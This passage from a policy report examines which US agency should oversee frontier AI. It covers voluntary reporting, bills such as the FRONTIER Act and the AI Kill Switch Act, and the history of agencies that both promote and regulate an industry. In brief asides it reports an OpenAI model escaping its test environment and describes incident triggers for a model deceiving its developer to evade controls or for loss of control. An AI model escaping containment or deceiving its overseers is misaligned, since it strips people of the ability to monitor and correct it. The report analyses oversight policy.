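| --- | --- |
| Training runs planned for the next six months | Nothing routine; a developer may raise a model it is building |
| Large computing clusters | Nothing routine; some details may emerge from joint work on data-center security |
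| Who holds the weights and how they protect them | Whatever a company agrees to discuss |
| Results of the company's own red-team tests | Whatever a company agrees to share, plus the government's classified tests of hacking ability |
| Corrections to incomplete answers within 14 days | No deadline |

Hardware is the biggest gap, because a company that rents out a huge cluster without training a frontier model has little reason to participate. Participation is uneven even among the leading firms. AI Now lists Microsoft as a participant in the framework, but Microsoft is not one of the accord's six signatories. The Congressional Research Service warns of coverage gaps if major developers decline to participate. Those with the most to hide are probably the most likely to decline, so the government would learn less about the companies that concern it most.

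The law on false statements makes this worse. It applies to information that a company volunteers, so a developer can be prosecuted for lying to the NSA about its security, but generally not for saying nothing, because it had no duty to speak. A cautious company lawyer might well advise answering as few questions as possible.

The arrangements can also change quickly. In May, the White House had CAISI delete an announcement of new testing agreements within days of posting it. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Axios that the administration's willingness to change course rapidly made its policy less predictable. The next president could revoke the June order as easily as Trump revoked the 2023 one, and the companies could then stop sharing their models without breaking any federal reporting law.

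## Which agencies have bills in Congress chosen?

Most bills name the Commerce Department. Since December 2024, members of Congress have written at least nine bills and drafts that would give Commerce all or part of the job of overseeing frontier AI. None had become law by early December 2026. Few of them would make companies report training runs or computing clusters, which was the main purpose of the 2024 BIS proposal. Most instead call for safety plans, audits and reports of accidents.

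### The 2024 framework

In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published a framework for keeping AI from helping anyone carry out biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attacks. It would have required developers to notify a federal overseer before training a frontier model and to get a license before releasing it. Companies that sold or rented out large amounts of computing power would have had to report large purchases and verify their customers' identities. The framework is closer to the BIS proposal than any 2026 bill is, but it went further than BIS by calling for licenses.

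They suggested four possible overseers without choosing one: a committee of existing agencies, like the one that reviews foreign investments; the Commerce Department, which could draw on both NIST and BIS; the Energy Department, with its laboratories and supercomputers; and a new agency.

That December the four, joined by Senator Maggie Hassan, chose Commerce. Their Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act would have created an AI Safety Review Office there to examine frontier models before release. It would also have put duties on owners of large data centers and sellers of advanced chips. The senators introduced it about two weeks before that Congress ended, when Romney was retiring, and it lapsed without passing. The 2026 bills will also lapse if they have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

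### Obernolte and Trahan's bills

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan chose CAISI in the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft they published on June 4, 2026. Large developers would have to report "critical safety incidents" to the center, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Private auditors of AI developers, called independent verification organizations, would also send it their findings, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Violations could cost a developer up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

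Most of the criticism concerned the draft's proposal to block state laws on developing AI models for three years, which Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation called a "generational mistake". The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

Two bills then took up parts of the draft. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which Obernolte introduced on June 18, would put CAISI into law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee approved it 29–0 a week later, making it the only 2026 bill discussed here known to have cleared a committee. The bill would strengthen the office that might one day receive reports, but it would not require anyone to file them.

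The June draft authorized $100 million a year for CAISI from fiscal 2027 to 2029, as FedScoop reported, while the narrower bill authorizes $20 million a year through 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte called the $20 million "insufficient." He offered and then withdrew two amendments, one to raise it to $100 million and one to lift a cap on the number of technical experts the center could hire. The $20 million would be double the maximum Congress provided CAISI for 2026. It would pay for about 100 engineers at the top federal salary of $195,200, with nothing left for their benefits or for chips. Congress would still have to provide the money each year, because an authorization only permits spending.

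### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23 as H.R. 9925, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill would move the work from CAISI to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write the rules, read the filings, keep a public registry of developers and license the auditors. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint this official. The president appoints most under secretaries with Senate confirmation, so senators would lose their usual chance to question the appointee.

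The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. This is the BIS threshold, but BIS left open how to count fine-tuning, and the bill counts it together with the original training.

The under secretary could raise the threshold but not lower it. This protects small companies from an agency that wants to regulate more. But if better methods let developers train dangerous models with less compute, the under secretary would have to ask Congress for a new law to cover those models.

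A developer's duties would grow with its size. All frontier developers would publish a report on each new model when they deploy it and tell the under secretary about critical safety incidents. Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also register, publish a safety framework and hire an auditor every year. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would need a licensed verification organization to assess them continuously.

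The developer in the earlier example trains a model from May 1 to late September and gives it to trusted partners on November 1. Under the BIS proposal, the government would have learned of the run on April 15. Under the FRONTIER Act, it might not learn of the run until November, unless someone stole the weights or the developer lost control of the model. The run costs nearly $700 million, so a company that spent little else on AI would fall below the $1 billion threshold and would not have to register.

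The bill is better at catching accidents. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, notes that three of the four triggers for an incident report require no actual harm: unauthorized access to the weights, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. The June draft lacked the deception trigger, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. That trigger applies only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

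The penalties are much higher than under the Defense Production Act. A large developer that failed to register for the 145 days of the example run could owe up to $145 million if a court treated the failure as a single continuing violation. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) leaves collection to the Attorney General and to state attorneys general who choose to take part, so the under secretary would have to persuade one of them to bring a case. The summary also does not mention funding for the new office.

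The Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order suspending work on a model, or its use, after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, with possible renewal. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. After that, the developer could go to court. The penalty for ignoring an order could reach $10 million a day.

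In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a September committee vote on the FRONTIER Act and new language in the bill on containing models, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). Trahan has since revised the bill, keeping the regulator in the Commerce Department but no longer overriding stronger state laws. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version, though Trahan says they are still talking.

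### Narrower bills and other homes

The AI Incident Reporting Act would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Secretary of Commerce within seven days. Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas introduced the bill on June 25 (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). After receiving a report, Commerce would have 48 hours to tell congressional leaders about the most serious cases. Commerce would also decide which models the law covers, after consulting developers.

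Four weeks later, Moran and Representative Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow or shut them down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so. The secretary would have to consult Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026). The bill conflicts with the July FRONTIER Act, which would make the Commerce Secretary's emergency order the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophe. Congress would have to change one of the bills before it could sensibly pass both.

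The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have CAISI track how well AI systems can develop their successors, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would put a mandatory testing program in the Energy Department, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

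Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework for "catastrophic" AI risks in October, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. She seems to want several agencies involved. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*, she called for the government to lead testing, with help from the national laboratories and from experts in cybersecurity, biodefense and nuclear security. Her call for testing doesn't specify which agency would receive companies' reports.

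### The December proposals

The SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act, both from the first week of December, are stricter. Like the revised FRONTIER Act, they would set up a regulator in Commerce with the power to block dangerous models, and neither would override stronger state laws. Democrats and at least one Republican have quickly changed what they will support. In September, Senate negotiators were still working on a draft that combined a power to block models with a ban on state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

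Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released the SAFE AI Act as a discussion draft on December 2. It is the only bipartisan bill of the three, as Maloy is a Utah Republican. The bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone uses them, including the company's own staff. The Secretary of Commerce could stop a release. Companies would have to meet federal safety standards and report incidents, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

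The draft also lets CAISI require companies to set and obey limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the "inputs" to developing them. The most obvious input is computing power, and to enforce a limit on it, CAISI would need to know how much each company was using. The sponsors present this authority as a way to control the pace of AI, but it could well lead to a training-run report. Most of the draft takes effect only after 18 months, which would be December 2028 if Congress passed it in June 2027.

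Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on December 3, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organizations would do the assessments. Schiff had called in September for "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). A developer would have to identify itself to get approval, but by then it has usually finished the training run.

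| Proposal | Agency in charge | What companies would report | Main powers | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Romney group's framework, April 2024 | Undecided | Planned training runs; large purchases of computing | Licensing | Led to the December 2024 bill |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, December 2024 | New office in Commerce | Frontier models before release; data centers and chip sales | Review before release | Lapsed in January 2025 |
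| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | CAISI | Incidents and audits | Fines | Discussion draft |
| AI Security and Innovation Act, June 2026 | CAISI | Nothing | None over companies | Approved by House Science |
| AI Incident Reporting Act, June 2026 | Secretary of Commerce | Dangerous capabilities, breaches and incidents | Choosing which models to cover | Introduced |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New under secretary in Commerce | Registration, audits and incidents | Temporary suspension; fines through attorneys general | Introduced; Trahan has a revision |
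| AI Kill Switch Act, July 2026 | Homeland Security | Chiefly a duty to keep a shutdown mechanism | Ordering a slowdown or shutdown | Introduced |
| SAFE AI Act, December 2026 | CAISI and Secretary of Commerce | Incidents; evaluators work inside the company | Safety standards, blocking, limits on pace | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act, December 2026 | New regulator in Commerce | Independent assessments | Approval before release | Introduced |

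Only the two 2024 proposals contain a true requirement to report compute or training runs. The later bills often use computing power to decide who must comply, without requiring companies to report how much they use. None of them appears to require routine filings from a company that owns a huge cluster and only rents it out. If Congress wants to know about training runs before they start, it will have to add a requirement for advance reporting to whichever bill it takes up.

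### What OpenAI and Anthropic asked for

Both companies also want Commerce to have the job. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) asks Congress to make CAISI permanent, give it access to classified computing, and have its director report to the Secretary of Commerce or another senior cabinet official. Once CAISI had enough staff, the most capable models would need a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and the developer could release the model if CAISI missed its deadline.

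OpenAI's plan does not propose that companies report training runs or clusters. Companies would give CAISI measurements of their progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development, and would report incidents involving "deployed models". Read strictly, that term excludes a model that escapes from a company's own test environment, as an OpenAI model did about seven weeks after the company published the plan.

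Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a markup for the Institute for Security and Technology, objects that the evaluation is only as strong as CAISI's staffing, because a slow evaluator loses its chance to influence the decision. She also warns that Congress could preempt state laws years before the federal tests exist. Because there are only about five frontier labs, she argues, government assessors might be faster and more independent than the private assessment industry OpenAI wants to build. OpenAI acknowledges the staffing problem and would phase in the duties, and a deadline prevents an underfunded office from holding up every release. But if CAISI gets $20 million a year, Khan's worry about a slow evaluator is more realistic than the worry about delayed releases.

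Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October after a leak, would put Commerce in charge but require it to get a federal court's approval before blocking a model. The judge would decide "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, users and the public. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, adds that evaluators could certify themselves and that Commerce could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that auditors would compete to be the cheapest and least bothersome. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the judge would not have to consider the harm of leaving a dangerous model in use.

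Anthropic took a tougher position in June, when it proposed a testing regime like the one for aircraft, in which the government could block or reverse a deployment. Its caution in October is understandable after the administration used export controls against it and declared it a supply-chain risk. But the FRONTIER Act handles the danger of such actions better. It lets the Secretary act immediately in an emergency but requires the Secretary to defend the order before a judge if the company objects. Under Anthropic's draft, the model could stay in use during the legal dispute. Hashim praises the draft's provisions on company security, containment failures and automated research, and Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company would revise the draft's language on state laws.

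### Why Commerce keeps winning

The simplest reason is that CAISI already exists, so a sponsor can expand it instead of designing a new office. Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, a paper from a center-left think tank, calls CAISI "an obvious choice" to decide whether a model is safe to release because its job is already to evaluate models. Commerce also ran the only federal reporting program so far, which drafters can copy.

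The alternatives have political problems. Objections in Congress to CISA have helped hold up a long-term renewal of a 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information, so a sponsor who needs Republican votes has a reason to avoid choosing that agency. A free-standing agency, which a few members favor, would need a new budget and new leaders while Republicans are trying to shrink the government.

The number of bills also overstates how many people have independently chosen Commerce. Obernolte led the Great American AI Act, the AI Security and Innovation Act and the FRONTIER Act, and Trahan's revision comes from the same draft. If these count as one decision, sponsors have made perhaps six separate choices of Commerce. Even those sponsors read one another's bills and hear from the same companies. The pattern shows that Commerce is an easy choice to defend, but it is weaker evidence that Commerce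 would do the work well.

### Do committees explain the choice?

Another explanation is that members of Congress give work to agencies their own committees oversee. A committee that writes an agency's laws can question the agency's leaders and change its powers, so committee members gain influence when the agency grows. The candidate agencies answer to different committees.

| Candidate | House committees | Senate committees |
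| --- | --- | --- |
| BIS | Foreign Affairs for export controls; Financial Services for the Defense Production Act | Banking |
| CAISI | Science | Commerce |
| Energy Department | Energy and Commerce; Science for research; Armed Services for nuclear weapons | Energy and Natural Resources; Armed Services |
| Homeland Security and CISA | Homeland Security | Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs |
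| NSA | Intelligence; Armed Services | Intelligence; Armed Services |
| New independent agency | Probably Energy and Commerce, perhaps with Oversight | Probably Commerce, perhaps with Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs |

Obernolte and Trahan fit the theory fairly well. Both are prominent members of the House subcommittee on commerce, manufacturing and trade, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*, and Obernolte also sits on House Science. Their FRONTIER Act would require an annual report on the auditing industry to House Energy and Commerce and Senate Commerce.

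Committee seats do not explain most other sponsors' choice of agency. Of the four senators behind the 2024 framework, only Senator Moran sat on Senate Commerce. King sat on the Energy committee and Reed on Banking, so members had a stake in several of the options. None of the SAFE AI Act's three sponsors sits on House Science or on Energy and Commerce, and Schiff does not sit on Senate Commerce. Hawley and Blumenthal chose the Energy Department, but neither is on the Senate's Energy committee. Representative Moran is the clearest exception, since he picked Commerce in June and Homeland Security in July while holding the same committee seats.

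Committee jurisdiction better explains which part of Commerce the sponsors pick. None of these bills gives the lead to BIS, although BIS wrote the 2024 rule. A bill that built on BIS's export-control or Defense Production Act powers would probably go to the Banking committee in the Senate, and to Foreign Affairs or Financial Services in the House. The main sponsors of AI bills have less influence on those committees. Creating a new under secretary or using CAISI helps keep the bill in friendlier committees. Sponsors could have other reasons for passing over BIS, but going through its committees would be at least an inconvenience.

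Committees also affect which bills advance. The AI Security and Innovation Act went only to House Science and cleared it in seven days. House Science mainly handles research and technical standards, so it suits a bill that funds a laboratory. A bill that fines companies involves interstate commerce, which Energy and Commerce handles, and broad bills can go to many committees at once. H.R. 8516, an April bill from Lieu and Obernolte, went to Science, Energy and Commerce, Agriculture and others. Each committee can delay a bill or ask for changes, so sponsors have a reason to start with a voluntary program and leave compulsory reports for later.

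In late 2026 senators were also arguing about whether to create a separate AI committee. A committee that could write legislation could choose BIS, CAISI or a new agency regardless of which existing committee would otherwise get the bill, but if it could only hold hearings, the Commerce and Banking committees would keep control of legislation. Committee leaders rarely give up that control willingly. When the Senate reorganized its oversight of Homeland Security in 2004, it left the Coast Guard and airport security with the Commerce Committee, although the 9/11 Commission had urged Congress to put the whole department under one committee in each chamber.

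Democrats will take control of Congress in January, as Hashim and colleagues note, and Cantwell would normally become chair of Senate Commerce. Her interest in the national laboratories could lead to a larger role for the Energy Department in testing. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects more congressional investigations of AI companies and advises them to check that their voluntary commitments match what they tell Congress and regulators. Companies may come to prefer one confidential filing with a Commerce office to repeated requests from committees, though a reporting law would not stop those requests.

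## Can one agency both promote an industry and police it?

Most bills in Congress would give frontier AI oversight to the Commerce Department, which is also promoting American AI exports. An agency has a dual mandate when the law requires it to both promote and regulate an industry. The US government has given several agencies dual mandates and later separated the two roles, usually after an accident.

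### How promotion can weaken regulation

Shared leadership can cause trouble. A secretary who runs both promotion and enforcement decides which one gets the money, and may have to approve an investigation of a company and announce its biggest foreign contract in the same week. Japan's nuclear safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power until the Fukushima meltdown of 2011. The government then replaced the safety agency with a new one under the Environment Ministry, according to Carrigan's *Structured to Fail?* (2017), a book on regulators with more than one job.

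Success is also easier to measure in promotion than in safety regulation. Biber (2009) argues in *Too Many Things to Do* that agencies consistently neglect goals that are hard to measure and that get in the way of goals they can measure. An agency can put a dollar figure on an export contract but can't count the accidents its inspectors prevented. In late 2025 the International Trade Administration, Commerce's trade-promotion arm, announced in its *Press Releases* $20 billion in deals with Saudi Arabia and a record for contracts won abroad. A safety office in the same department would have no comparable number to report.

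Promotion also makes officials depend on companies' goodwill, because they need companies to join trade missions and share their business plans. An official who has spent a year helping a company win a contract may be slow to recommend fining it. Biber points out that an agency can neglect a goal in this way without being captured by the industry.

### Four separations

| Agency | Duties it combined | What changed | Legal basis |
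| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atomic Energy Commission | Developing nuclear power; reactor safety | Two separate agencies | Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 |
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Promoting civil aviation; air safety | Congress deleted the duty to promote; the agency stayed whole | Federal Aviation Reauthorization Act of 1996 |
| Minerals Management Service | Leasing offshore oil fields; collecting revenue; drilling safety | Three offices in the same department | Interior Secretary's order, May 2010 |
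| International Trade Administration | Promoting exports; licensing sensitive ones | Separate bureau in the same department | Export Administration Amendments Act of 1985 |

In the 1960s and early 1970s, critics accused the Atomic Energy Commission of writing rules too weak to prevent a meltdown. In 1965 its experts updated an estimate of the damage from a major reactor accident and found that it would be worse than previously estimated, but the commission withheld the study from the public until 1973. The 1974 act made a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission responsible for safety and transferred the old commission's regulatory staff to it.

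Four years after the new commission opened, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. President Carter's commission of inquiry found that the regulator still had some of the old promotional attitude. Reactors did become more reliable in the 1980s and 1990s, with far fewer emergency shutdowns. The accident probably contributed more to this than the split did, because it led to stricter rules on training and control rooms and prompted the power companies to set up their own inspection body. In 2024 Congress moved partway back toward the old mandate by telling the commission to revise its mission statement so that regulation does not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power.

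The FAA is hardly an example of separating promotion from policing. On May 11, 1996, ValuJet Flight 592 caught fire and crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. Three months earlier, FAA staff had suggested that the agency consider re-certifying the fast-growing airline, but the agency did not act. Accident investigators partly blamed the FAA, which had declined to require smoke detectors and fire suppression in that type of cargo hold after a similar fire in 1988. The Secretary of Transportation publicly vouched for the airline after the crash, but it stopped flying five weeks later under FAA pressure.

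That October, Congress removed the FAA's duty to promote aviation. The legislators who negotiated the final text said they meant to address public perceptions of a conflict, not to change the agency's organization or functions. The risk of dying on a US airline flight fell by roughly 80 percent over the next decade, but the FAA credits much of that decline to a program in which it worked with airlines and manufacturers on safety data. The agency also continued to defer to industry. In 2008, FAA whistleblowers told Congress that a supervisor had let Southwest Airlines fly dozens of planes that had missed inspections. House investigators who studied the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, found that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers at Boeing's urging.

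The Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in April 2010, killing 11 workers and spilling several million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. About a month later, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced that he would break up the Minerals Management Service, which he said had "three distinct and conflicting missions". He could do this by order because an earlier secretary had created the service that way in 1982. By October 2011, separate offices handled revenue, leasing and safety. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office reported that the new safety bureau's restructuring had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its oversight, and that it still used investigation procedures from before the disaster. The Gulf has had no spill on that scale since 2010, but such spills are so rare that their absence is weak evidence of how well the new bureau works.

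The export-control case is the closest to today's choice because Commerce kept both export promotion and licensing. Until the 1980s, its International Trade Administration both promoted exports and licensed the sale of goods with military uses. Senator Jake Garn wanted to move licensing out of the department. In 1985 Congress instead gave export control its own under secretary within Commerce, and in 1987 the department opened the bureau that is now BIS.

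Between 1985 and 1990, Commerce approved licenses for about $1.5 billion in sensitive exports to Iraq, both before and after the split. In 1991 the department's inspector general found that officials at the new bureau had altered dozens of license records before giving them to Congress. But the White House wanted better relations with Iraq in those years, so a licensing office in another department might well have approved many of the same sales.

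There is no good evidence in any of the four cases that the separation itself improved safety. New rules, leaders and money usually arrived at about the same time, so the effect of the separation is hard to isolate. The cases are also a biased sample, because Congress rarely holds hearings on the structure of an agency that has combined both jobs without a disaster.

### What broader data show

*Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan 2012), the dissertation that became the book, avoided this bias by comparing 144 federal agencies. The White House budget office graded nearly every federal program between 2002 and 2008. Carrigan took the results portion of the grade, scored from 0 to 100, for 1,062 programs and averaged these scores by agency, giving better-funded programs more weight. Carrigan classified an agency as a multiple-purpose regulator if it had at least one regulatory program and at least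 one program of another kind.

| Type of agency | Number | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regulation only | 11 | 63.3 |
| No regulation | 95 | 56.2 |
| Multiple-purpose regulator | 38 | 47.9 |

The multiple-purpose regulators scored about nine points below all the others combined, and a gap that large would arise by chance less than 2 percent of the time. The gap grew to 9.5 points after Carrigan adjusted for funding and for how liberal or conservative experts considered each agency. It was the same size when he instead adjusted for differences between departments.

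These results support the common suspicion of dual mandates, but not the usual explanation that promotion crowds out regulation. If it did, the regulatory programs in these agencies should have scored lower than the other programs, but they scored 49.0 and the others scored 48.2. Carrigan also used a survey of federal employees, in which 29 percent of those at multiple-purpose regulators strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, compared with about 32 percent elsewhere. This confusion explained part of the performance gap, but not most of it. A later article, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (Carrigan 2018), found that agencies do worse as their number of programs grows, so part of the problem may be that they have too much to do.

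The main weakness of the data for choosing an AI agency is that the "other" programs included grants, research and public services as well as promotion. A regulator that also hands out research grants has a milder conflict than one that sells its industry's products. The grades may also have been political. They came from President George W. Bush's budget office, and a difference in political reputation like that between the Labor Department and the more conservative Interior Department corresponded to about 11 points, more than the gap Carrigan was studying. Comparing agencies also cannot show what would happen to any one of them if Congress split it.

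Carrigan's history of the Minerals Management Service departs further from the standard story. The service's revenue collectors worked largely apart from the staff who oversaw drilling, and he found little sign in budgets and congressional hearings that collecting money had weakened safety regulation. Leasing and safety staff did work closely together, so development could take priority over safety. But Carrigan attributes the service's preference for development mainly to pressure from politicians and a public that wanted more drilling, which a separate safety office would also have faced.

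Bank regulation offers similar evidence. *Financial Regulatory Agency Behavior* examines annual reports from three federal bank regulators from the 1960s to 2006 and finds that the agencies' attention to consumer protection rose and fell with politics, financial crises and their own histories. It expresses doubt that agency structure has been an important cause of regulatory failure.

Biber is more willing to blame structure, but he thinks splitting an agency is not always practical because its goals are often too closely connected. He suggests using a second agency as a check. That agency could have a right to comment, which takes few resources but is easy to ignore, or a right to block decisions, which is more effective but leads to delays and lawsuits. Congress could also make an agency develop better measures of the goal it neglects, though he expects staff to resist if that goal does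 not fit their idea of the agency's mission.

### Why governments keep combining the jobs

Promoting an industry and policing it can conflict as goals even though they require some of the same work. Before 1982, the Interior Department divided offshore leasing and safety between two agencies that coordinated badly. The department created the Minerals Management Service partly to fix this. Judging what a seabed holds and judging whether someone can drill there safely require much of the same geology. Economists have long argued for giving such tasks to one organization when doing one helps with the other.

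The Federal Reserve's leaders made this argument after the 2008 financial crisis, when Congress considered taking bank supervision away from the Fed. Ben Bernanke and Paul Volcker told a House committee that the Fed's expertise suited it to overseeing large banks, and defenders added that examining banks gave it useful information for setting interest rates. Critics replied that the Fed might set interest rates to protect troubled banks it had supervised badly. Congress let the Fed keep bank supervision but created a vice chairman for the job. Congress also moved consumer protection to a new bureau, housed at the Fed but free of its control.

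The argument for shared expertise applies to only part of Commerce. BIS knows who buys advanced chips and CAISI knows what models can do, so a reporting office would benefit from working closely with both. It would get much less from the trade-promotion staff, who might at most know which foreign data centers American companies plan to build. The need for expertise is therefore a good reason to put reporting near BIS or CAISI, but it does little to justify putting it under the same leaders as export promotion.

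### Commerce's stake in selling AI

The export program began with Executive Order 14320, which required Commerce to promote complete packages of American AI. Each package must include hardware, data systems, models, security and applications. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) invited groups of companies to apply and offered the winners introductions to foreign governments, referrals for federal financing and faster review of their export licenses. Under the notice, winning does not guarantee a license.

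Groups of companies submitted 78 applications (International Trade Administration, *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps*, 2026). In November, Commerce chose the first 33 groups for what it now calls the American SI Exports Program (Stan, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, 2026). American diplomats will offer the groups' packages to foreign buyers from a "menu".

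The office that lost control of export licensing in the 1980s now chooses which companies get priority in licensing, which partly undoes the separation made then. BIS can still refuse those companies, and officials may only be sparing approved sellers a pointless wait. But a licensing officer who holds up one of these applications delays a sale that the Secretary has publicly endorsed.

Many companies that would have to file training-run reports could be in the program. *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI ‘national champions’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration planned to name those three companies among more than two dozen "national champions" that it would help to sell abroad. Commerce would then be promoting two of the leading developers while checking their filings. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) worry that the program will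 just approve deals that companies would have pursued anyway. They want the government to use it as a tool of foreign policy. That would give officials more reason to turn down some deals, but it would also tie the companies more closely to the president's diplomacy.

On November 16, the day it named the 33 groups, Commerce also tightened its rules on selling AI chips to data centers abroad (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang. So the department can promote and restrict the same industry on the same day, at least when a scandal pushes it to act.

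The government also has a financial interest in some chip sales. In December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China if the government got 25 percent of the revenue. On January 13, 2026, BIS began reviewing license applications for these chips case by case instead of presuming it would deny them. The next day, Trump put a 25 percent import tariff on the chips. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Washington security think tank CNAS, says that together these measures amount to an export fee. *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, suggests that the tariff may be a way around the Export Control Reform Act, which forbids charging fees for license applications.

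Huang told House committees that the administration first proposed a 50 percent share of revenue, he suggested 15 percent, and he eventually accepted 25 percent, according to BigGo Finance's *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (2026). Commerce has licensed nearly 580,000 of the chips. At an assumed price of $25,000 each, the government's share would be about $3.6 billion.

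Very little of this money has arrived. A Commerce official told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" of H200 chips had reached China (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). Bloomberg reported that Nvidia had stopped selling AI chips there by November (*Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026). Tariff revenue also goes to the Treasury, so BIS officials do not increase their own budget by approving a sale. The arrangement matters more as a precedent, because a president who has bargained over the government's share of an export may start to treat other security decisions about the same companies as negotiable.

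In July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that some lawmakers had considered moving CAISI to the Energy, State or Defense Department, citing two people familiar with talks in the House Science Committee. The lawmakers were concerned that Commerce's mission of creating economic growth could sometimes clash with CAISI's priority of ensuring safety. Their concern is weak evidence that Commerce's mission has already changed any safety decision. A move would also not necessarily remove the conflict, because the Energy Department is promoting AI for scientific research through its Genesis Mission and the Defense Department buys from the same developers it would oversee.

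### Reports and licenses

A conflict of interest does the most damage when an agency has to approve or refuse something. Suppose a developer belongs to one of the 33 export groups, and American diplomats are offering its newest model to a foreign government. If Commerce licensed models, refusing this one could prevent the deal, so the Secretary would have an obvious reason to approve it. The Secretary would not face that decision if Commerce only received reports, and accepting the developer's notice would not harm the department's interests.

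Much of a reporting program is also easy to measure, which helps with the problem Biber describes. Anyone with access to the records can check how many companies filed on time and how quickly the agency answered. Judging whether officials asked the right questions is much harder, and a department that wanted to avoid trouble could accept vague answers without breaking any rule. It could also file away a worrying report without acting on it, much as the Atomic Energy Commission did with its accident study.

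Setting the threshold gives the Commerce Department another chance to favor the industry. Because the FRONTIER Act's threshold could only go up, companies would have a good reason to lobby for an increase, and people worried about safety could at best prevent one. Congress could put the threshold in the statute and require Commerce to explain any increase publicly, or get a second agency's consent, before making it.

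Reporting would create its own conflict of interest because the filings would be useful to Commerce's trade-promotion staff. The filings would show which companies planned to build large clusters and how soon their next models might be ready. Officials choosing export groups could use this information to favor one developer over another, and a company outside the program might suspect them of doing so even if they never opened its file. The Trade Secrets Act may not stop one part of Commerce from using information that another part collected. A reporting statute could bar trade-promotion staff from seeing the filings and require a log of everyone who opened them.

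These protections would be enough only if the agency did little more than collect and check reports. The FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act would each also let the Secretary of Commerce stop a model. A troubling report could then lead directly to a decision that might cost an American company a foreign sale, and the Secretary would be making that decision while also in charge of the export program.

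## Could the Bureau of Industry and Security run it?

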